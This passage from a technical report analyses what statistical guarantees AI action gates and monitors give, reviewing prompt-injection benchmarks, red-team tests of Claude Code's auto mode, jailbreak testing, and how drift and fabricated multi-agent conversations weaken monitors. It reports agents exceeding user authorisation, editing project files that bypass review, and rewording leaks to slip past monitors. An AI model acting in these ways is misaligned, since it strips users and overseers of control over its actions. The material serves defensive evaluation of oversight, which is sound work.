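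In another of Ray's models, the best gate's decisions depend on what it has already blocked. The first proposal scores high 40% of the time, and it is dangerous with probability 80% if it scores high and 20% if it scores low. If the gate blocks the first proposal, the agent makes a second, which always scores low. The second proposal is dangerous with probability 60% if the first scored high and 2% if the first scored low.

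A gate that blocks only high scores therefore stops the first danger but often allows the second, and 36% of episodes end in harm. To reduce this to 5%, the operator can choose randomly between a strict and a lenient policy at the start of each episode. If the threshold stays fixed throughout each episode, the gate blocks an average of 1.14 safe proposals per episode. This falls to 0.86 if the threshold can vary by step, and to 0.55 if it can depend on the earlier score. A gate should probably use a lower threshold for a proposal that follows a high-scoring one it has just blocked.

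### Running the agent again with a gate

Ray also reran a real agent, using Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo with a gate in place. The agent worked on banking, Slack, travel and office tasks that contained instructions planted to divert it. Each condition had 949 episodes. Ray fixed the thresholds by hand at 0.5 for the 3B monitor and 0.7 for the 7B monitor, so the results carry no conformal guarantee.

| | No gate | Qwen2.5-7B monitor | Qwen2.5-3B monitor |
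|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The 3B monitor reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but much of the reduction may have come from blocking so many calls. A gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would also stop most attacks that depend on a single call. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the 3B monitor blocked 85% of the calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B monitor's smaller effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the task groups.

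Ray then repeated 389 episodes from the other three groups and compared each episode with and without the gate. With the 3B monitor, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the 7B monitor, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as proof that blocking changed what the agent did next. That is plausible, but some of them may be due to chance, because the agent's behaviour also varied without a gate. The number of successful ungated attacks fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs of the same episodes.

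In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) traced what happened after individual blocks. They tested AttriGuard, a gate that checks whether an agent would still propose the same call if outside text had less influence over it. In 70 runs where outside text conflicted with the user's request, the gate blocked 13 proposals for a particular unauthorised action. In 12 of those cases, the agent went on to do what the user had asked. The gate also blocked nine authorised proposals, and the agent did not achieve the authorised result in any of those runs. The sample covers only 14 tasks, but it suggests that the number of blocks alone can be a poor guide to how much they interfere with the user's task.

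The same study found a fault in the version of AttriGuard it tested. Some blocks caused the next batch of tool calls to skip the usual check. This affected 18 sensitive calls, two of which carried out the unauthorised action. A bound on the monitor's miss rate can't cover actions that the monitor never scores.

### Calibrating for the agent's response

Ray's split-budget guarantee holds however the agent responds to blocks, provided that the dangerous actions it proposes afterwards still resemble those in the calibration set. An agent that rewords a leak until it gets past the monitor would break this condition. Whole-episode calibration has a similar problem, because episodes recorded without a gate may not resemble episodes with one.

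An operator could avoid the problem by ending each episode at the first block. Until then the gate has allowed every action, so an agent that doesn't know about the gate behaves exactly as it would without one, and the old logs are still a reasonable guide to its behavior. But every false block would then end a task, so in the earlier example with 50 safe actions, about 64% of tasks would stop early.

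If the agent is allowed to continue, the operator needs data from runs with the gate switched on. But those runs reflect the threshold in use at the time, and changing the threshold may change the agent's behaviour again. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) addresses this by choosing thresholds in stages. It uses data from past deployments to find a threshold that is safe to deploy next, then repeats this with the new data. The guarantee accounts for the change in behaviour that each new threshold causes.

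### Limiting how far a new agent departs from a safe one

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the agent's behaviour instead of a gate's threshold. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The developer starts with an old policy that meets the risk limit and a new one that performs better but may be unsafe. The method limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under the old policy.

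Let *π*₀(*a*|*x*) be the old policy's probability of action *a* in situation *x*, and *π*(*a*|*x*) the new policy's. The combined policy is proportional to

min(*π*(*a*|*x*), *β* · *π*₀(*a*|*x*)),

where *β* now stands for the cap, not the miss rate. Suppose the old assistant attaches a full customer spreadsheet to 1% of emails and sends a summary with the rest, while the new one attaches the spreadsheet to 20%. A cap of 3 cuts the 20% to 3%, which becomes about 3.6% after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

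To choose the cap, the developer reweights labelled actions from the old policy, so that an action the combined policy would take three times as often counts three times as much. The developer starts with a very low cap and raises it until the weighted risk, including an allowance for the unseen next action, would exceed the limit *α*. This works because the developer can calculate how the change of policy alters the probability of each action, even without knowing how the world will respond.

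The expected loss is then at most *α* + max(*α*, *B* − *α*)*ε*, where *B* is the largest possible loss and *ε* measures the relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration example is replaced. With a limit *α* of 5%, a maximum loss of 1 and an *ε* of 0.02, the expected loss is guaranteed to be at most 6.9%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which take too much computation in practice, so Prinster and colleagues use approximations.

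The tests of policy control covered choosing training data and a sequence-design task that imitates a problem in molecular biology, but not agents that use tools. In the sequence task, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals broke the constraints in later rounds. The method kept this rate under control, and setting the limit on it above 60% slightly improved the final results because fewer attempts were wasted. Such a limit is far too loose for an agent that sends emails or transfers money.

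The guarantee also assumes that the new policy faces the same mix of situations as the old one. But each action in a task affects the next situation, so to cover the whole task, a developer would have to treat the entire episode as one action. The probability ratios for the individual actions would then multiply. If the new policy were 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 100 actions, it would be nearly 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole episode. A cap on this ratio low enough to be safe might leave the new agent behaving almost exactly like the old one.

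## What do the published error rates of a deployed gate establish?

Miss rates in published tests of auto mode, the gate in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, range from 5.7% to 81%. None of these figures comes with a conformal or high-confidence guarantee. Each is the rate observed on one set of actions, so its usefulness depends on how many independent cases the set contained and how closely they resemble the actions a user's agent will propose.

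Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. The announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and by late November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

### How auto mode decides

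Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers:

1. Tools that only read or search run without review, and so do calls that match the user's own allow rules. Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
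3. A classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. The call runs if the model allows it, but if the model flags it, the model rereads the same input, reasons step by step, and gives a final verdict.

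The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the tools' results, which may contain planted instructions.

After a block, the agent receives a reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When the feature launched, a run with no user to ask ended at this limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such a run now continues without the blocked action, so the limit no longer caps the number of retries in those runs.

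### The March figures

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. It measured misses separately, on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | False blocks, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
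|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can overturn a block but can't add one, so it lowers the false-block rate and raises the miss rate. We can calculate from the table that it releases about 95% of the safe calls that the first stage flags, 11% of the flagged overeager actions, and 4% of the flagged synthetic leaks.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 calls the second stage would prevent about 809 false blocks and let through one more dangerous action. That seems reasonable for a coding agent, but an operator whose agent transfers money might prefer the first stage alone.

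The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it rests on only 52 overeager actions, of which the gate missed 9. The exact 95% interval (the Clopper–Pearson bound, applied on both sides) runs from roughly 8% to 30%. Even a perfect score on 52 cases would have shown only that the miss rate was below 5.6%. The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower, roughly 4% to 7%, but it applies only to leaks that Anthropic generated for the test.

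The first-stage rate of 6.6% can't come from a single count of misses in 52 cases, since 3 misses would give 5.8% and 4 would give 7.7%. Some of the rates may therefore be averages over several runs. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers but doesn't add cases.

The interval also doesn't account for two likely sources of bias. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage and to compare versions of the classifier's input, so the true miss rate may be higher than 17%.

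In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent might overwrite the branch's history. The request doesn't mention overwriting the history, but the classifier counts it as consent. Anthropic tried a version that received only tool calls, not user messages. It missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

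The false-block rate of 0.4% comes from a large sample of 10,000 calls, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. However, Anthropic doesn't state whether those calls include file reads and project edits, which skip the classifier and can't be blocked. If they do, the false-block rate among the calls the classifier reviewed is higher than 0.4%.

### Auto mode compared with people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in which they had to approve the agent's commands. Once in each session, the study replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The published counts are enough to fill in the full table:

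| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A gate that blocked a command whenever either the tester or auto mode rejected it would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

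The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were working in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. An engineer protecting a real database would probably do better. So the experiment is good evidence that auto mode does better than habitual clicking, but much weaker evidence that it does better than careful review. Habitual clicking seems common in practice. Users now approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they push back more when they read what they are approving.

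The 89% is harder to interpret than the 13.6%. The study had 1,053 people, but Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only 20, the classifier faced only 20 distinct problems, and the large number of people gives little evidence of how it would handle a new one. The study also reports no false-block rate, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts but pointed out that it still let 11% of the commands through.

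A high number of blocks doesn't show that a gate is stopping dangerous actions, because false blocks alone could produce it. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the gate is effective. But if the gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe calls and its errors are independent, about 10% of sessions consisting of 26 safe calls would include a denial.

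Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Unlike the experiment, this comparison uses real work. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The rates also apply only to flagged sessions.

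### From 12% to 7% after hardening

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

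On these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is fairly good evidence that the improvement was real, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to attacks it had no access to.

The headline fall in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, combines the unseen attacks with the shared ones. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks had also started at 12%, the changes would have brought it to about 7.8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%). Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate an interval for the 7%, and it warns against treating the figure as the miss rate on real traffic.

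### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A successful attempt would have meant serious harm to the user, such as fraud or stolen data. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

If the 720 attempts were independent, the perfect-run calculation would give an upper limit of 0.4% on the success rate at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/720)). But ten runs of one scenario, like rewordings of one leak, may provide little more evidence than a single run. If they provide no more, the test amounts to 72 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 4% (1 − 0.05^(1/72)). Even this limit assumes that the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks that matter.

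The result also provides little evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would produce no successes about half the time. When an agent ignores a planted instruction, it never proposes the dangerous action, so the attempt doesn't test the gate.

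The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was attacked in the same test while running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, show the effect of a gate more clearly. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time (137 successes) with full access and 5.83% (42 successes) with Codex's automatic reviewer switched on, a reduction of about two-thirds. The attackers had optimised their scenarios against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how any of these systems would fare against attacks designed for them.

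Later in August, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a working attack on auto mode. This is compatible with the test result, since a low average success rate over a fixed set of scenarios doesn't rule out a successful attack outside that set.

### Why an independent test found 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous requests. In a typical one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other people's jobs have similar names. The benchmark has 128 such requests, covering old code branches, cluster jobs, stored files and services that need a restart. For each request, a fixed rule determines which items the user has authorised the agent to change.

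The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unauthorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Ji and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole requests instead of single actions, to allow for dependence between actions in the same request.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the actions (36.8%) never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. In many of these cases, the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, so it edited the file that recorded the system's state. Here are the results for each route:

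| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Project edits, no review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The unreviewed edits probably make the overall figure worse than what most users would experience. The benchmark counted removing an entry from a local file as deleting the stored object it described, but on many real systems such an edit would leave the object in place. Some teams keep live settings in project files, though, and they are exposed to this gap. Improving the classifier would not close it, because these edits are never sent to the classifier.

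The 70.3% is a better measure of the classifier itself, and it is still about four times Anthropic's 17%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, even with only 52 cases in Anthropic's test. The rates differ because the tests used different kinds of actions. Anthropic took its cases from ordinary work, where an agent occasionally went too far. Ji and colleagues put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so almost every decision required judging exactly what the user had consented to. Anthropic had already traced most of its misses to this judgement.

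One gate could produce both figures. Suppose it misses 10% of clear violations and 70% of ambiguous ones. Its miss rate will be about 17% on a collection where 12% of the dangerous actions are ambiguous, and 70% on one where all of them are. Both rates are correct, so users need to know which collection their own work resembles. Ji and colleagues also caution against comparing their rate directly with Anthropic's.

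The false-block rates differ for the same reason. Most calls in ordinary coding are obviously harmless, so a gate can block only 0.4% of them and still block 31.9% of authorised actions that look much like unauthorised ones. When the targets were high-impact, such as production services, the overall false-block rate in the stress test rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

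The benefit to the user was small on these tasks. The agent safely completed 32.8% of them with auto mode and 29.7% with no gate. The benchmark is limited because it used simulated systems and ran each request once. A language model also labelled each action as authorised or not, although a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

### When the command doesn't show the danger

Some misses happen because the gate doesn't have the information it needs. The command "make clean && make" is meant to delete old build files and rebuild a program, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives one example in which the command removes only the build files and another in which it removes the source code and its entire history.

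Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so their results reflect auto mode's design more than the version Anthropic's customers use. They counted tasks that ended in harm, which also depends on how often the agent proposes something harmful. On 682 coding tasks with various dangers, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without approval. On 102 tasks where the danger was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. Each hidden-danger task also had a safe version with the same request and command, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of these safe versions.

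The same study replaced auto mode's classifier with a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the approving model what changed. With the same agent and approving model, harm on the hidden-danger tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and the system blocked only 2.0% of the safe twins. This is evidence that better information can reduce both kinds of error at once. The method relies on restoring files from a snapshot, which can't undo an email or a bank transfer, so those actions would need a simulated recipient.

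### What hours of red-teaming measure

Hours of red-teaming, in which testers try to break a safeguard, are even harder to turn into an error rate. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the second generation without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. Anthropic counts one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand queries. That is not a miss rate, because the attempts are not independent samples of future attacks, and one working method can be used many times. Even if testers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, finding none in 1,700 hours would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with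 one every 570 hours, and 570 people could do that much work in an hour. The hours are better evidence of how much effort an attack takes for people with the testers' skills, but only for the kind of failure they were looking for. According to Anthropic, testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Yet three days after the model's release in June 2026, the US government restricted access to it over a narrower bypass that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

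## Which guarantees hold when the distribution of actions changes?

Suppose an operator calibrates the email gate in January, while the assistant works for a letting agency. By June the assistant also serves a hospital, half of its users write in Welsh, and its developer has replaced the model that drafts the emails. Nobody made these changes to defeat the gate, but the leaks the assistant now proposes may look quite different from those in the calibration set.

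The $500 daily cap still holds, but the limits on the monitor's miss rate depend on which leaks are likely. Opoku and Banahene point out that once the distribution has changed, no method can certify the same risk without an assumption connecting the old data to the new. The available fixes differ mainly in their assumptions and the data they need.

A limit on the miss rate still holds if the only change is that dangerous actions become more frequent. If the operator replaces the monitor, they can score the old labelled emails with the new one and choose a new threshold. New users, a new tool or a new agent model are harder to handle because they change the dangerous actions themselves.

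### What a frozen threshold keeps

Once the operator has fixed the threshold, the dangerous actions that the gate would miss form a fixed set *M*. Let *P* be the old distribution of dangerous actions and *Q* the new one. The miss rate was *P*(*M*) and is now *Q*(*M*). Two inequalities limit how much it can grow:

*Q*(*M*) ≤ *P*(*M*) + TV(*P*, *Q*)

*Q*(*M*) ≤ *P*(*M*) × (largest value of *Q*(*a*)/*P*(*a*) for any action *a*)

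The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of actions, so it limits how much the probability of *M* can change. The likelihood ratio in the second inequality is how many times as common an action has become among dangerous actions. If no action is more than five times as common as before, no set of actions is either. A 1% limit therefore becomes 11% when the total variation distance is 0.1, or 5% when the largest likelihood ratio is 5.

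Which inequality is more useful depends on the change. Each row below starts from a miss rate of 1%.

| Change among dangerous actions | Distance | Largest ratio | Limit from distance | Limit from ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool accounts for 10% of them | 0.10 | infinite | 11% | none |
| Leaks in Welsh grow from 1% to 5% | 0.04 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| Half of the old kinds vanish and the rest double | 0.50 | 2 | 51% | 2% |

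A gate can reach these limits or come close to them. If it misses every unsafe action that uses the new tool and 1% of the other unsafe actions, its miss rate is 10.9%. If it misses every Welsh leak and nothing else, its miss rate rises from 1% to exactly 5%.

The guarantee depends on the distance between the old and new distributions of the monitor's scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the distributions of actions. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about prediction errors. Suppose the hospital adds a legal notice to every email. Old and new emails then have no texts in common, so the distance between their distributions is 1. But if the notice doesn't change the scores, the miss rate stays the same.

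The operator rarely knows either number. Estimating them directly takes new examples of dangerous actions, and an operator who has enough of those could test the gate on them instead. Opoku and Banahene tried to estimate an allowance for drift from features of an agent's runs, using a different measure of distance. After the change, the median allowance was 0.675, or 67.5 percentage points, while only 0.3% of runs were failures that the system had accepted. An allowance that large is too loose to certify anything useful, and they present it as a warning signal rather than a guarantee.

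### Reweighting the old examples

If the operator can tell which kinds of action have become more common, the old examples can be reweighted to represent the new ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration example by its likelihood ratio, much as conformal policy control does with an agent's actions. The method applies to covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same.

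If an email with a certain text and recipient is as likely to be a leak as it was before the change, the ratio for leaks is proportional to the ratio for all emails. The constant of proportionality cancels out of the weights, so the operator can estimate the weights from unlabelled logs.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When they changed the mix of inputs, ordinary conformal intervals contained it only 82.2% of the time. Weighting raised this to 90.8%, but in that test they knew the exact ratios of the new input density to the old one.

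For a gate, let *w*(*x*) be the weight of the new action *x*. A threshold qualifies if

(weight of missed examples + *w*(*x*)) / (weight of all examples + *w*(*x*)) ≤ *α*.

With equal weights, this is the (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) rule. Suppose the calibration set holds 190 English leaks and 10 Welsh ones, and half of all leaks are now in Welsh. Each English leak gets a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and each Welsh leak gets 0.50/0.05, or 10. At a 5% target, the threshold for a new English email may miss up to 18 of the English leaks but none of the Welsh ones. The threshold for a new Welsh email has to catch all 200 leaks, because the new email alone carries 10/210, or 4.8%, of the weight.

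Tibshirani and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative:

(Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ².

Here, reweighting leaves the operator with the equivalent of 38 of the 200 examples. If the calibration set contained no Welsh leaks, reweighting could not make up for their absence. The same is true of actions that use a tool the agent didn't have in January.

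Estimating the ratios can also fail without visible signs. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) trained a simple model to tell old inputs from new ones and used its output as the ratio. The model worked from embeddings, the lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represent each text inside a monitor. For three of the four monitors, it separated old from new so completely that no old example was rated as similar to the new inputs, and every weight fell to the minimum allowed, 0.1. Equal weights are the same as no reweighting, so the correction had almost no effect.

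On a set of real jailbreak prompts, compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised the share of cases in which the prediction set contained the right label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, another safety model. The target was 90%. However, all of Leong's calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the mix of labels changed along with the inputs. The improvement is an empirical result that the covariate-shift theorem doesn't explain or guarantee.

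### When the same input gets a different score

A monitor also reads the history, so its score can change even when the action stays the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured a change in history's effect on four open language models answering multiple-choice questions. They calibrated sets of answers that contained the right one 90% of the time. When they added a fabricated conversation in which other AI agents all chose the same wrong answer, the sets for the same questions contained the right answer only 73.9% of the time.

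Coverage fell much more on some questions than it did on average. Hu and Su also combined the four models into one predictor and looked at questions on which its confidence in the right answer was just high enough for the prediction set to include that answer. Coverage on those questions fell from 87.3% to 47.4%.

Reweighting can't fix this because the questions were exactly as common as before, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the weights change nothing. The operator could count the conversation as part of the input, which would make this a covariate shift. If agents drifted into agreeing with each other, logs might then be enough to estimate the ratios. But Hu and Su consider someone who fabricates the conversation and can change it after the operator estimates the ratios.

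Calibrating on questions that came with the misleading conversation restored 90% coverage, but it made the system ask a person far more often. Under Hu and Su's rule, the system acts alone only if its prediction set contains a single answer, and otherwise asks a person. It acted alone on 44.6% of questions before the misleading conversation was added, and on 3.6% after recalibration. Hu and Su tested question answering, not gates, but a monitor that reads messages from other agents could have the same weakness.

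### Giving recent examples more weight

Sometimes the operator knows only that old examples are less relevant than new ones. Barber and colleagues let the operator choose weights in advance and give a limit on the damage that remains. If the examples are independent, the miss rate can exceed its target by at most

2 × Σ*w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / (1 + Σ*w*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution that produced example *i* and the current one. The factor of 2 comes from the proof, which swaps the new action with an old one and so changes two places in the data. The frozen-threshold limit avoids this factor, but it assumes that all the old examples came from a single distribution.

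Suppose the operator collected one leak a day for the past 200 days, and the distance from today's distribution grows by 0.001 for each day we go back. The leak from *k* days ago has weight *ρ*ᵏ. The target is 5%.

| *ρ* | Most that drift can add | Weight of the new action | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 20 points | 0.5% | 25% |
| 0.98 | 9.1 points | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| 0.90 | 1.8 points | 10% | only block-all qualifies |

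Discounting older data faster reduces the harm from drift but leaves less data to calibrate on. With *ρ* at 0.90, the new action's weight is already above the 5% target, so the gate has to block every action. The operator can choose weights without knowing the distances exactly, but needs a rough idea of them to know the resulting limit. If the distribution has not changed, the distances are zero and the original guarantee applies in full.

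These weights work well when the distribution of actions drifts slowly, but they help little when the developer has just added a new tool. Examples from before the change are uninformative about that tool, however recent they are.

### Adjusting the threshold after each mistake

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method starts from a working target *α*₁ and corrects it after every round. For a gate that limits misses, a round is one dangerous action, and the correction is

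*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and *γ* is the step size. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the working target by 0.95 percentage points and each catch raises it by 0.05 points. The gate then uses the threshold that matches the new working target.

The proof is simple. If the working target falls below zero, the gate blocks everything, so it can't miss and the target rises again. If it goes above 1, the gate allows everything and the target falls. The working target therefore never strays more than *γ* outside the range from 0 to 1. Since it is the running total of all the corrections, this puts a limit on the average error over *T* rounds:

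|average error − *α*| ≤ (max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*) / (*Tγ*).

With a starting target of 5%, a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, the right side is 0.96/10, or 0.096, so the method guarantees a miss rate of at most 14.6% over the first 1,000 dangerous actions. Over the first 10,000, the limit is just under 6%. If 1% of actions are dangerous, reaching 10,000 dangerous actions takes a million actions in total.

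A larger step size tightens the limit but makes the gate erratic. At a step size of 0.1, the slack over 1,000 rounds is about 1 percentage point, but a single miss would lower the working target from 5% to −4.5%. The gate would then block everything until about nine more dangerous actions had been proposed.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility. Intervals with a fixed calibration failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to its 90% target over two-year windows. An investor may be content with 90% coverage over two years.

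An average over time protects much less when the gated actions are irreversible. A 5% average miss rate over 1,000 attempted leaks permits 50 misses, and all 50 could come in the week the hospital joins. The gate would then become stricter and bring the average back down, but the medical records would already have been sent to strangers. Even a useless monitor can meet the target average, because the method can alternate between blocking everything and allowing everything.

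*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) partly addresses this with bounds for shorter periods. It drops several assumptions that the 2021 analysis needed for such bounds, including that the size of the shift is known. Misses can still cluster within a shorter period.

### The missing labels

Adaptive conformal inference also requires feedback after every round on whether there was an error. A forecaster can measure a stock's volatility the next day, whatever the forecast was. The operator of a gate usually doesn't get this feedback, because the logs don't show which decisions were wrong. The operator may learn of a missed leak only when somebody complains, and of a false block only when a person reads the blocked email.

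Ignoring the missing labels would make the gate less safe. Suppose nobody reports the misses and the operator counts every dangerous action as a catch. With the settings above, each dangerous action would raise the working target by 0.05 percentage points. After 1,000 of them, the target would have risen from 5% to 55%, and the gate would allow about half of all leaks.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. In each round, the system either returns a set of possible labels or requests the true label from a person, but never both, so it gets no feedback on whether the sets it returns are right. It makes these requests at random, and each answer shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that input. Over time, the system favours the thresholds that do best.

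With *N* candidate thresholds and *T* rounds, the method asks in a fraction 1/*T*^(1/3) of the rounds. The expected share of rounds in which it returns a set that contains the true label is at least

*β* − (2√(ln *N*) + 1) / *T*^(1/3),

where the operator chooses *β*. For 32 thresholds and 6,404 rounds, the deduction is about 25 percentage points, so a setting of 95% guarantees only 70%. Cutting the deduction to 5 points would take about 840,000 rounds and 8,900 answers from people.

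Skalse and colleagues tested this on prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. Their classifier sorted prompts into 14 categories, one safe and 13 for different risks. They trained it on plainly worded prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on that kind of prompt to 59.1% on prompts reworded to hide the danger. On the reworded prompts, with *β* at 75% and 64 thresholds, the sets contained the right category in 72.1% of rounds, far above the guaranteed level of about 48%. The system received the true label in only about 5% of rounds.

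However, the sets contained three categories on average. A gate has to turn each set into a verdict, and the cautious rule, blocking whenever the set includes any risk category, could block a lot of safe work. The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of inputs doesn't depend on the system's decisions. That assumption fails when an agent rewords an email after a block.

### Evidence that is valid at every moment

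A Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the number of examples was fixed in advance. If labels arrive gradually and the operator recalculates the bound after each one, stopping as soon as the gate passes, the chance of passing a bad gate rises above the stated 5%.

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that permits such repeated checks. It works like a series of bets against a hypothesis, here that every dangerous action has at least a 5% chance of getting through. The operator starts with a stake of 1 and chooses the size of each bet, *λ*, before seeing the next label. A catch multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.05*λ*, and a miss multiplies it by 1 − 0.95*λ*. If the hypothesis is true, the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching 1/*δ* is then at most *δ*. The operator can therefore reject the hypothesis at 95% confidence whenever the stake reaches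 20.

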